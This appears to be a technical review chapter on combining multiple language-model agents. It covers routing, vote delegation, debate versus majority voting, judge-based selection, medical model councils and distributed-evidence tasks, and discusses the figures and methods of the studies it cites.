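Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, distinguish three cases. If the agents are about equally good at every subject, it makes no difference which one answers. If one agent is better than the others at every subject, the system should always use it, unless it costs too much. Routing questions to different agents improves accuracy only when different agents are best at different subjects.

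Their own data contain a small example of this third pattern. They gave multiple-choice mathematics questions to people and to Meta's Llama-3-70B.

| | Elementary | High school | College | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 55% | 44% | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | 62% | 44% | 51% | 52% |
| Better of the two | 80% | 55% | 51% | 62% |

To measure how worthwhile it is to select agents, Bhatt and colleagues divide the accuracy of perfect routing by the accuracy of choosing an agent at random. Here the ratio is 62/56, or about 1.11. But always using people, the best member, would achieve 60%, so perfect routing adds only about two points. A ratio well above 1 can mean only that one bad agent lowers the accuracy of random choice.

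The system learns each agent's accuracy during use by counting its right and wrong answers in each subject. To choose an agent, it multiplies the agent's accuracy on the current subject by its overall accuracy. This can favour a good all-rounder over a specialist. On college mathematics, for example, the model scores seven points higher than people, but the two products are almost equal, at 0.267 for the model and 0.263 for people.

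Routing by subject also needs more test data than choosing one best member. If a builder spreads 100 questions over ten subjects, each agent's score in a subject is based on ten answers. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, the standard error of that score is about 15 percentage points, so the router will often choose the wrong agent.

In another experiment, 80 people could answer each question themselves or hand it to the model or to another person. They were right 58% of the time when they chose freely and 61% when the system suggested whom to use. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people are poor at choosing helpers. But participants gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for using the model. In all three subjects, an average participant would have scored higher by working alone, so the experiment does not show how well people delegate when delegating is in their interest.

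### When routing pays

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, May 2026) gives exact conditions under which routing beats the group's best member or a fixed weighted average. In its theory, each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the group's forecast is a weighted average of these probabilities. A router can change the weights from question to question. Handing the decision to one agent is the extreme case, in which that agent gets all the weight.

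They score forecasts by the Brier loss. For each option, take the difference between its probability and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better. If agent $j$ has loss $r_j$ and weight $\pi_j$, the group's expected loss is

$$\sum_j \pi_j r_j - D_\pi,$$

where the diversity $D_\pi$ is the weighted average of the squared distances between the agents' forecasts and the group's. Suppose two agents give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their losses are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The average forecast of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the diversity.

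From this formula, Bause and colleagues derive two conditions, with every term averaged over the questions.

- Routing beats the best member if the specialisation gain plus the remaining diversity exceeds the routing regret. The specialisation gain is how much lower the loss would be if the best agent for each question answered it, instead of the best member answering everything. The routing regret is the extra loss from giving weight to agents other than the best one for the question.
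- Routing beats a fixed weighted average if it lowers the weighted average of the agents' losses by more than the diversity it gives up.

Both conditions come from rearranging the formula. Builders can use them to identify what they would need to measure, but not to predict whether a particular router will work.

Bause and colleagues also consider an ideal case in which every agent has its own speciality. Suppose there are five agents, five equally common subjects and four options per question. The specialist in a subject gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and the other four agents give every option 25%. Averaging the five forecasts then gives the right answer a probability of 38%.

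| Method | Brier loss | Names the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect routing | 0.013 | 100% |
| Router that picks a non-specialist half the time | 0.382 | 62.5% |
| Average of the five forecasts | 0.513 | 100% |
| One agent for every subject | 0.603 | 40% |

On the Brier loss, routing beats averaging as long as the router picks a non-specialist on fewer than 68% of questions. But as Bause and colleagues point out, averaging still picks the right answer, though with less certainty, giving it 38% and each wrong option 21%. A router that picks a non-specialist half the time therefore scores better than averaging on the Brier loss, even though it gets the right answer much less often. A builder who needs answers rather than probabilities should compare accuracy directly.

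A plain vote lacks this advantage if the four non-specialists have to guess. The specialist's vote is then counted alongside four random ones, and the right answer wins only about half the time, with ties broken at random. If agents without relevant knowledge can abstain, the vote is always right.

Routing can correct the group's answer when the non-specialists share a mistake. Suppose each of the four non-specialists assigns 15% probability to the right answer and 50% to the same wrong one. The average forecast, including the specialist's, is then 30% for the right answer and 41% for the wrong one, so averaging fails while a router that picks the specialist succeeds. Bause and colleagues assume here that the specialist is also the most confident agent, which makes it easy to find.

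An overconfident agent can mislead a router just as it can a confidence-weighted vote. In the earlier case where the non-specialists have no idea of the answer, imagine that one of the five agents claims to be 95% sure every time. A router that follows the most confident agent will always pick this one, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 40%. Averaging the forecasts does no better, because the false 95% narrowly outweighs the specialist's 90%. A plain vote, which ignores confidence, is still right about half the time.

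Bause and colleagues also tested whether weights that vary by question help in practice. They let five copies of one model discuss each question, which shifts influence between the copies, and compared the result with fixed weights fitted to the same questions. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, discussion scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, by at most 2.7 points. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and no special prompts, discussion scored 82.6% and fixed weights scored 82.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. On a test of social bias, discussion sometimes scored higher than fixed weights and sometimes lower.

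### Overruling the majority

A router usually chooses an agent before any agent has answered, while a judge first reads the answers and often the arguments too. The judge can therefore follow the majority on most questions and overrule it only when it sees a reason to. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the majority raises accuracy only if the minority is right in more than half of those cases.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, June 2026) tested two judges on this task. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first alone and then after two rounds of debate. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (about a quarter). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect judge of the splits would have raised this to 84.3%.

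One judge, GPT-4o, read the whole debate and made a ruling. It sided with the dissenter 164 times and was right in 70 of those cases (43%), so overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o overruled the majority too readily. It had some ability to recognise a correct dissenter, since random intervention would have been right only 25.5% of the time.

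The other judge, Minority Sentinel, is a small statistical classifier that combines many decision trees. It does not answer the question itself. Instead, it estimates the probability that the dissenter is right from 22 features of the debate:

- ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning
- four describe the votes, such as how many agents changed their answer
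- eight come from GPT-4o, which scores the reasoning on each side without seeing the correct answer

The classifier overrules the majority only if the probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the split questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. It overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points, to about 76%. It found fewer correct dissenters than GPT-4o did, but wrongly overruled the majority only nine times, compared with 94 for GPT-4o.

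The classifier did best on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where all 11 interventions were right and accuracy rose by eight points. In arithmetic, a dissenter can point to a specific mistake, and doing so leaves a clear trace in the debate. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, the classifier intervened only once.

The gain of 1.71 points is probably too optimistic, because He and colleagues chose the threshold for each benchmark that gave the best result on the same predictions they then reported. It is also unsurprising that accuracy rose on all six benchmarks under this method, since a high enough threshold leaves nearly every majority decision in place. With a single threshold for all the benchmarks, also chosen in hindsight, the gain was 1.08 points.

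Most of the useful information came from the agents' behaviour, since the gain was still 1.43 points without GPT-4o's eight scores. But training the classifier takes several hundred debates with known answers, and a builder who has that much labelled data could also use those debates to set voting weights or find the best member.

### Passing votes to better-informed agents

Under liquid democracy, each voter can either vote or pass its vote to someone it considers better informed, who can pass it on again. Whoever ends up voting casts all the votes passed to them as well as their own. The German Pirate Party has used this system for its members' decisions. The system seems well suited to a group in which some agents know that they lack the knowledge to decide well.

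Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, show that delegation can make a group less accurate even if everyone delegates only to more competent voters. In one example, a central voter is right 80% of the time, and the others are each right two thirds of the time and know only the central voter. If they all delegate to the central voter, the group is right 80% of the time. If everyone votes directly and independently, the group does better than that once there are five voters.

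| Number of voters | Everyone votes | Everyone delegates to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 80% |
| 21 | 95.2% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

When an agent delegates its vote to a stronger one, the group counts the stronger agent's judgment again but loses an independent judgment. The log-odds rule would give the central voter as much weight as two other voters, regardless of the group's size, whereas delegation gives it everyone's votes.

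Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule for delegating avoids this problem. A rule is local if each voter decides by looking only at the voters it knows and at which of them are more competent than itself. No such rule can sometimes improve noticeably on direct voting while also ensuring that any loss it causes shrinks to nothing as the group grows.

In their proof, Kahng and colleagues take any rule under which voters sometimes delegate and construct a network where many voters are in the situation that leads them to delegate, and all of them know the same $k$ experts. If each expert is right with probability $p$, all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, which does not shrink as more voters join. The network also has enough other voters to make a direct vote almost certainly right, but too few to outvote the experts once the experts hold the delegated votes. No voter can avoid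 the problem alone, because none can see how many others have chosen the same experts.

As a remedy, Kahng and colleagues propose capping the number of votes any one voter can collect. This requires a coordinator who can see all the delegations, which is hard to arrange in a political party but easy in an ensemble, where the program that counts the votes can enforce the cap. Finding the best possible set of delegations is much harder. In the journal version, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) cite a later proof that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

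*When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) proves more favourable results for networks without a dominant centre, such as those in which everyone knows everyone or nobody knows more than a limited number of others. In these networks, the group benefits when voters delegate to a randomly chosen acquaintance who is more competent than they are, provided that votes do not become concentrated in a few people. One of the conditions is that average competence is slightly below one half, so that a direct vote would tend to be wrong and a modest number of delegations can reverse the result.

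These theorems concern very large groups whose members can tell who is more competent. A group of five AI agents is small, and its members may not know which of them to trust.

### Vote-passing among samples of one model

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* tested vote-passing in June 2026 on an ensemble with no expert. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced 128 chains of reasoning for each of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. Each question's chains formed 16 groups of eight, and each group acted as one voter.

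1. Each group votes for the most common answer among its eight samples.
2. It keeps a share of its vote that depends on how far the samples agree. A group whose samples all agree keeps its whole vote, and a group with widely scattered answers keeps little.
3. It passes the rest to other groups, giving more to those whose written reasoning is similar to its own.
4. Those groups keep and pass on shares in the same way, until all the votes have settled on answers.

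This procedure was right on 42.2% of questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the 16 groups. At least one group had the right answer on 44.7%. Delegation corrected the majority's answer on 366 questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 185.

The comparison favors delegation in two ways. It counted tied majority votes as wrong, although a coin toss would have broken some of those ties correctly. The majority vote also gave a group whose samples split five to three the same weight as a unanimous one. Delegation uses that difference, so part of its advantage may come only from information that the grouping discarded. A plurality vote over all 128 samples would have been a stronger test.

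According to the paper's analysis, the whole gain came from deciding when to delegate. The experiment covered 25 combinations of rules for how much to keep and whom to trust. Adding a rating of the recipient groups' quality never improved the results, and in 11 combinations it made them significantly worse. Similarity of reasoning still mattered. A program that compares texts will score those about the same question as much alike, and the gain disappeared unless the experiment first removed what the texts had in common.

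A simplified model shows when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose $k$ groups choose answer A and $m$ choose answer B, with $n = k + m$. Groups on side A keep a share $\alpha_A$ of each vote they receive, so for every vote they cast they pass on $r_A = (1-\alpha_A)/\alpha_A$. A fraction $\lambda_A$ of what they pass on crosses to the other side. Define the same quantities for B. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the final totals, A ends up with its own $k$ votes, minus those that cross to B, plus those that cross from B:

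$$M_A = k - r_A\lambda_A M_A + r_B\lambda_B M_B.$$

At a tie both totals are $n/2$. Substituting this and rearranging shows that B wins when

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m.$$

The majority therefore loses if its groups are unsure and send enough of their votes to the other side without getting as many back. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reasoned in unrelated ways, while the six had reasoned alike, so much of the majority's delegated vote went to the minority. The left side of the condition was about 5.4, which exceeded the vote margin of 4, so the right answer won. The condition predicted the result of the full procedure on 96.5% of the contested questions where one of the two leading answers won.

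The condition does not depend on which side is right. The procedure therefore relies on consistent groups being right more often, which was generally true here. Among the quarter of groups whose samples agreed most, 59% were right, compared with 35% of all groups. Asking the model to rate its own answers did not help, since only 32% of the quarter it rated highest were right. But on one engineering question, where seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose the same wrong one, the wrong groups were more consistent, so delegation gave the wrong answer. Letting inconsistent groups keep more of their votes would have given the right answer on that question, but the experiment produced no reliable way to identify such questions without an answer key.

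## Deliberation before the answer

Voting, weighting and routing select from answers that the agents have already given, while deliberation can change those answers. It can correct a wrong answer, but it can also persuade an agent to abandon a right one that a vote would have counted. Most debates end in a vote, so the useful comparison is between a vote before the discussion and a vote after it.

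### A debate, round by round

Choi and colleagues made this comparison in August 2025, using five copies of one model. Their basic protocol works as follows.

1. Each agent answers the question alone, at a temperature of 1.0 so that the copies differ.
2. A program sends every agent the question again, together with its own last response and those of the other four. The prompt asks the agent to treat them as advice and revise its answer.
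3. All five agents reply at the same time, ending with the answer in a fixed format that a program can read.
4. The second and third steps repeat for a set number of rounds, always with the latest responses.
5. The answer that most agents give in the last round wins.

Debate designs differ in which agents read each other's responses and in when the debate ends. In a sparse debate, each agent sees the responses of only some of the others. In a centralised debate, a single agent reads all the responses and writes an updated one. According to Tillmann, nearly all systems set a maximum number of rounds, and in one system an agent leaves the debate once it has given the same answer twice.

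Debate takes more computation than voting. With five agents and two rounds of debate, the agents write 15 responses and read 50, because each agent reads all five responses, including its own, in each round. A vote on the first answers needs five responses and no reading.

### What the exchange adds to the vote

Choi and colleagues used seven sets of questions: arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, common sense, and judging which of two responses is more helpful or harmless. This table shows average accuracy for two open-weight models.

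| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate scored higher than a single agent but lower than a vote that used a third as many responses. More rounds lowered the score. Sparse debate gave similar results, while centralised debate scored below a single agent for both models.

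For Qwen, most of this gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time before the debate and 76% after two rounds. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%, so debating made almost no difference. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points without arithmetic. The drop on arithmetic is strange, because a correct sum should be easy to recognise, and the format of the responses may partly explain it.

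The answer format can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues used a program from earlier debate research to read answers to school mathematics problems, the two-round debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. With their own fixed answer format, the debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The earlier program often failed to find a correct answer in the text, so some of the early evidence for debate may reflect answers that were easier to read after a second attempt.

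Stronger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the two-round debate scored 94.0%. Debate among three GPT-4 agents scored within about one point of a vote among the same agents on all four sets tried, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

The test with mixed agents used one Qwen model playing different roles, such as a doctor, a lawyer and a programmer, so it doesn't show what happens when separately trained models with different knowledge talk to each other. The vote won on mathematics, by 93.7% to 80.3%, and the two-round debate won on professional medicine, by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

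### Why counting answers cannot raise average accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent that starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each.

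With five identical agents, the expected number of right answers in the first round is three. On average, the counts therefore become 3 + 3 = 6 for the right answer and 2 + 2 = 4 for the wrong one, which is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, belief in the right answer rises to 7/10. If only two are right, it falls to 5/10. In symbols, if $p_t$ is the belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

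$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{beliefs after round } t] = p_t.$$

A martingale is a quantity that can change but has no expected change. The proof requires that each agent reads answers from agents that, on average, believe in the right answer as strongly as it does. Identical agents that all read each other satisfy this condition.

The model also explains why a vote can become less accurate while individual agents stay equally accurate. In the example, each agent is right 60% of the time throughout, but a vote of five agents is right 68.3% of the time before discussion, 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. Agents that have read the same answers tend to move in the same direction, so their errors become correlated and a vote can correct fewer of them.

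If the agents differ, their individual beliefs can change while the group's average stays the same. Suppose that in the running example of five agents, A has counts of 9 and 1, and each of the others has counts of 6 and 4. The expected number of right answers is 0.9 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.3. After one round, A's expected belief in the right answer falls from 90% to 82%, and that of the others rises from 60% to 62%. The average remains 66% because the 8 points A loses are matched by gains of 2 points for each of the other four.

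Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of real agents stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the model predicts. But their plots seem to start after the first exchange. Qwen agents working alone averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, and the first plotted value is 54.0%. If that value comes from the first round of debate, accuracy fell 27 points after the agents read the other responses once, so it did not behave as a martingale. On formal logic, average accuracy also fell from 49.4% to 40.5% between the first and fifth rounds.

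### Whether good reasons count for more

The more basic objection is that agents in this model count answers without judging the reasons for them, so a flawless proof counts as much as a muddled guess. Deliberation is meant to let an agent read another's argument, find the mistake in its own and change its mind, but the model leaves this out. The theorem therefore shows what happens when right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. Only experiments can show whether right answers are in fact more persuasive.

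A little arithmetic shows how much more persuasive they need to be. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right, $c$ the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer in a round, and $s$ the share of right agents that abandon it. Accuracy after the round is $p + (1-p)c - ps$, so it rises only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When half the agents are right, discussion raises average accuracy if wrong agents are more likely to be corrected than right agents are to give up their answer. When 80% are right, wrong agents have to be more than four times as likely to switch. If 5% of the right agents give up their answer, at least 20% of the wrong ones must be corrected just to keep the average from falling. More accurate groups have more right answers to lose, and discussion still has to beat a vote, which takes less compute.

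The balance may also depend on who is deliberating. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares groups whose majority starts out right with groups whose majority starts out wrong, and reports that debate helped humans correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models do the same.

Choi and colleagues tried making right answers more influential. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. The method needs an answer key, so it is useful only for indicating how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon right answers. It also overstates that loss, because every agent gets several attempts and keeps its first right answer. With enough rounds, even agents guessing at random would score 100% on yes-or-no questions.

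The versions that work without an answer key use the majority's answer in place of the correct one. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise responds as usual. Both make the debate more like a vote, which recovers most of the accuracy that the ordinary debate loses. They scored about 76.3% after two rounds, three points above the ordinary debate but still slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

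### Second thoughts or second opinions

In September 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič found much larger gains from discussion. Voting on the first answers of their 13 open-weight models hardly improved accuracy. The models then read each other's responses and revised twice. For teams of five, average accuracy rose from 34.1% to 61.9% on school mathematics (GSM8K), from 18.7% to 32.9% on the same problems with larger numbers, and from 31.3% to 39.7% on competition mathematics.

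The number of peers made almost no difference. On GSM8K, an agent gained 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 points with 29, which suggests that the benefit did not come from pooling many opinions.

The answer-first prompt is a more likely explanation. In the next round, each agent could read its own explanation from the previous round, so it could reason before answering. For example, the copy of Llama that answered 6 logs and then calculated 4 would now be able to read its correct calculation. The two models that reasoned before answering from the start gained far less, 3.2 and 6.7 points on average over the five sets of questions, and part of that came from voting. Other models gained up to 20.9 points.

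This also explains why the result differs from that of Choi and colleagues. Their agents could work through a problem before giving their first answer, so they had less to gain from reconsidering it.

But the experiment doesn't prove that the peers were useless, because it never had an agent revise its answer alone. The closest comparison is a single agent allowed five times as much text, which gained 12.4 points on GSM8K. The remaining gain of about 14 points could come from the agent rereading its own work, from the single peer, or from both.

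Accuracy after discussion peaked at a moderate team size on the mathematics and knowledge questions, then fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points as teams grew to 30. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that when several peers share a mistake, others are drawn towards it. On rough numerical estimates, where a wrong order of magnitude is hard to spot, revision changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

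When models answer before reasoning, revision also makes better use of computing power than voting. Two agents that revise twice get about 60% of GSM8K questions right with six responses per question, while a vote among 30 first answers gets 34.3% right. A builder who can let the models reason before they answer should probably do that first, then test whether discussion still helps.

### Ending a discussion by vote or by agreement

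Kaesberg and colleagues asked in February 2025 how the rule for ending a discussion affects the result. Three copies of Llama 3 8B with different personas discussed each question under one of seven rules.

Three of the rules required agreement with a proposed solution, from more than half the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them. The other four were ballots, which the agents held after three rounds:

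- one vote each
- a ranking of the solutions
- up to 25 points to divide among the solutions
- approval of as many solutions as the agent likes

The voting averages below exclude the approval ballot, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything. SQuAD scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference, and the other figures are accuracies.

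| Task | One agent, step by step | Voting rules | Agreement rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting works better for reasoning tasks, by an average of 13.2 points, and that requiring agreement works better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points. They suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while having to agree makes agents check each other's facts.

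The evidence for this division is thin. The two kinds of rule tied on StrategyQA, so voting's whole advantage comes from two tasks. One of them, MuSR, usually offers two suspects, so guessing should score about 50%. Scores below 30% suggest that many answers were missing or in the wrong form, and that the ballot fixed this by making the agents choose from a list. On SQuAD, voting was better when the text contained the answer, and agreement was better when it didn't and the agents had to say so. Agreement's lead on knowledge questions is small compared with the variation between runs, except perhaps on MMLU-Pro.

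The rules also changed how long the agents talked. Discussions that ended by agreement took 1.42 rounds on average, and those that ended by vote took 3.38. By default, one agent wrote the first draft and the others responded in turn, often polishing it without proposing anything of their own. A quick agreement may therefore mean little more than two agents approving the first one's draft.

The clearest lesson from this study is to collect independent answers before discussion. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. When the agents then saw only each other's solutions from the previous turn, with no other conversation, accuracy was 7.4 points higher than in an ordinary discussion. Making them exchange reasoning without final answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, which is some evidence against the view that discussion helps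 because agents share their reasoning, at least with a model this small.

Adding agents helped slightly on StrategyQA, but adding rounds before the vote tended to hurt. Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents to challenge the group's final answer. The agents objected to 75% of the wrong answers the experimenters had planted. But when the agents replaced the group's own answers, the new answers were no better overall, and on reasoning tasks about 3% were worse.

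### When a judge does the choosing

Kaushal and Singh (2026) argue in *DeliberationBench* that deliberation should have to outperform a good selector. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the five drafts for each question and picked the best. The three deliberation protocols used a ranking by GPT-4o-mini, a scoring sheet filled in by a deliberation agent, and a staged debate in which each draft had a defender and GPT-4o picked the winner.

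| Method | Share of wins | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o picks the best draft | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Staged debate | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Blind ranking | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring sheet | 0.6% | 8,346 |

The debate used two and a half times as many tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes) as the baseline and won far less often. It did no better on harder questions or when the drafts disagreed more, and it won 15.1% of the time when they disagreed most.

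But GPT-4o both picked the draft that the baseline submitted and judged the contest, so the baseline was almost guaranteed a high score, whether or not its draft was correct. The questions had reference answers, so Kaushal and Singh could have reported accuracy, but their main measure is the share of wins. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so the study's win rates are less useful than its cost figures. None of the protocols let the models revise their drafts, so the study compares ways of selecting an answer and provides little evidence about whether models change their answers during deliberation.

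### Who moves whom

If agents change their minds, it matters whose view they move towards. Bause and colleagues, whose conditions for routing also apply to discussion, measured this in May 2026. Five copies of a model discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and each could read what the others wrote. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini and two versions of Qwen2.5, and the copies were often told to play roles such as a mathematician or a careless student.

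The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula from research on human groups, was fitted to the discussions. It treats an agent's next belief as a blend of its original belief $s_i$, its current belief $b_i(t)$, and the other agents' current beliefs.

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr]$$

Here $\gamma_i$ measures how stubbornly the agent holds to its original belief, $\alpha_i$ is the weight it gives its current belief relative to its colleagues' beliefs, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives colleague $j$. Suppose an agent began 90% sure of an answer and is now 80% sure, while its colleagues' weighted average is 40%. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, its next belief is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 66%.

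From the fitted numbers, Bause and colleagues calculated how much each agent's original belief contributed to the final result. A few agents usually dominated, but they differed from question to question. The best single predictor of an agent's influence was its relative confidence, meaning how concentrated its original probabilities were on one answer compared with those of the second most confident agent. Confident agents were also more stubborn, and stubborn agents had more influence. A statistical model using confidence, agreement with the group and similar features was about 90% accurate at judging whether a given agent was the most influential, though with five agents, always answering no would be right about 80% of the time.

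Discussion therefore works much like a confidence-weighted vote in which nobody sets the weights, and an overconfident agent can mislead the group in the same way. Competent agents tended to have more influence, but the assigned role also mattered, so an agent may gain authority from how it presents itself as well as from what it knows.

The groups usually ended in consensus, even when they began with different answers. A final vote is then redundant, and five agents agreeing after deliberation is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than five agreeing before they had read each other's answers.

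### Medical councils

The case for deliberation is stronger when the answer is a plan or an explanation, because votes on such answers are hard to count, but one agent can combine the best parts of several drafts. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 written eye cases in February and March 2026.

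Each of the three councils had four models. The first contained leading commercial models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. The second contained faster commercial models, and the third contained open-weight models. Each member first gave a diagnosis, four alternatives and five steps for managing the case, then ranked all four responses without knowing which model had written each. One member, acting as chair, read the responses and reviews and wrote the final answer. Claude Opus 4.6 graded this answer against one prepared by specialists and decided whether following the council's answer could harm the patient.

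| Council | Correct diagnosis: average member / best member / council | Potential harm: average member / least harmful member / council |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 90.8% / 95% / 95% | 22.5% / 7% / 10% |
| Fast commercial | 86.5% / 95% / 96% | 31.8% / 9% / 16% |
| Open-weight | 83.2% / 92% / 91% | 38.5% / 28% / 22% |

Every council clearly beat its average member, and reduced harm more than it improved accuracy. In diagnosis, each council came within one case of its best member. The fast council was right on all 95 cases that GPT-5.2 got right, and on one more. A council would have been a good choice for a user who did not know which model was best.

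Each of the two commercial councils gave potentially harmful advice more often than its best member did. GPT-5.2 alone gave such advice in 9% of cases, and its council in 16%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro also wrote complete management plans more often than their councils did, so the chair must sometimes have dropped good advice or added bad advice. The open-weight council gave potentially harmful advice less often than any of its members according to the main judge, but a second judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, put the council's rate at 36% and that of one member, GLM 4.7, at 32%.

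Council answers were harmful far less often than individual ones. Councils also reduced harm from omission alone, which occurred in about 10% of council answers and 14% of individual ones, but they reduced other errors more. Omissions therefore made up a larger share of harmful council answers (60.4%) than of harmful individual ones (44.5%), which is why Misaghi and colleagues worry that councils leave out useful steps.

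The study does not show how much of the benefit came from the exchange. A council makes nine model calls per case (four answers, four reviews and a summary), while a single model makes one. Misaghi and colleagues did not test a vote on the diagnosis, which would have taken four calls, or a single model that reviewed its own work.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

So far, all the agents have had the same question and the same facts. If each has a different part of the evidence, a vote can fail completely, however competent the agents are, and they need to exchange some information. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong choice and the facts only individuals know reveal the right one.

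*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that there is a mudslide on its walking trails. North Hill looks like the worst choice.

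Each agent also knows one thing that the others do not. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway. No single fact is enough, and no agent is told that the others know anything different.

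On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before talking and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% with all the facts. Discussion helped both agents and humans, but it did not fully make up for starting without all the facts.

Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with complete information were right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they settled on what they all knew without asking what else the others might know. Models that reasoned better on their own did not reliably do better in groups.

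The size of the gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues built the test. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and they kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only their own share. This is reasonable for isolating the problem, but real tasks will often be less extreme.

Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of experiments in which groups spent much more time discussing facts they shared than facts only one member had. *Consilience* proposes a system that controls the conversation by deciding at each point whether to ask for missing evidence, clarify a disagreement, challenge an unsupported conclusion or stop. Li and colleagues also report that giving the exchange a simple structure substantially improved results across several families of models.

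A builder can often avoid the problem by collecting every agent's facts and giving them all to one model. When privacy or the volume of material prevents this, the agents have to exchange messages, and the protocol should make each agent report its facts before any agent proposes an answer.

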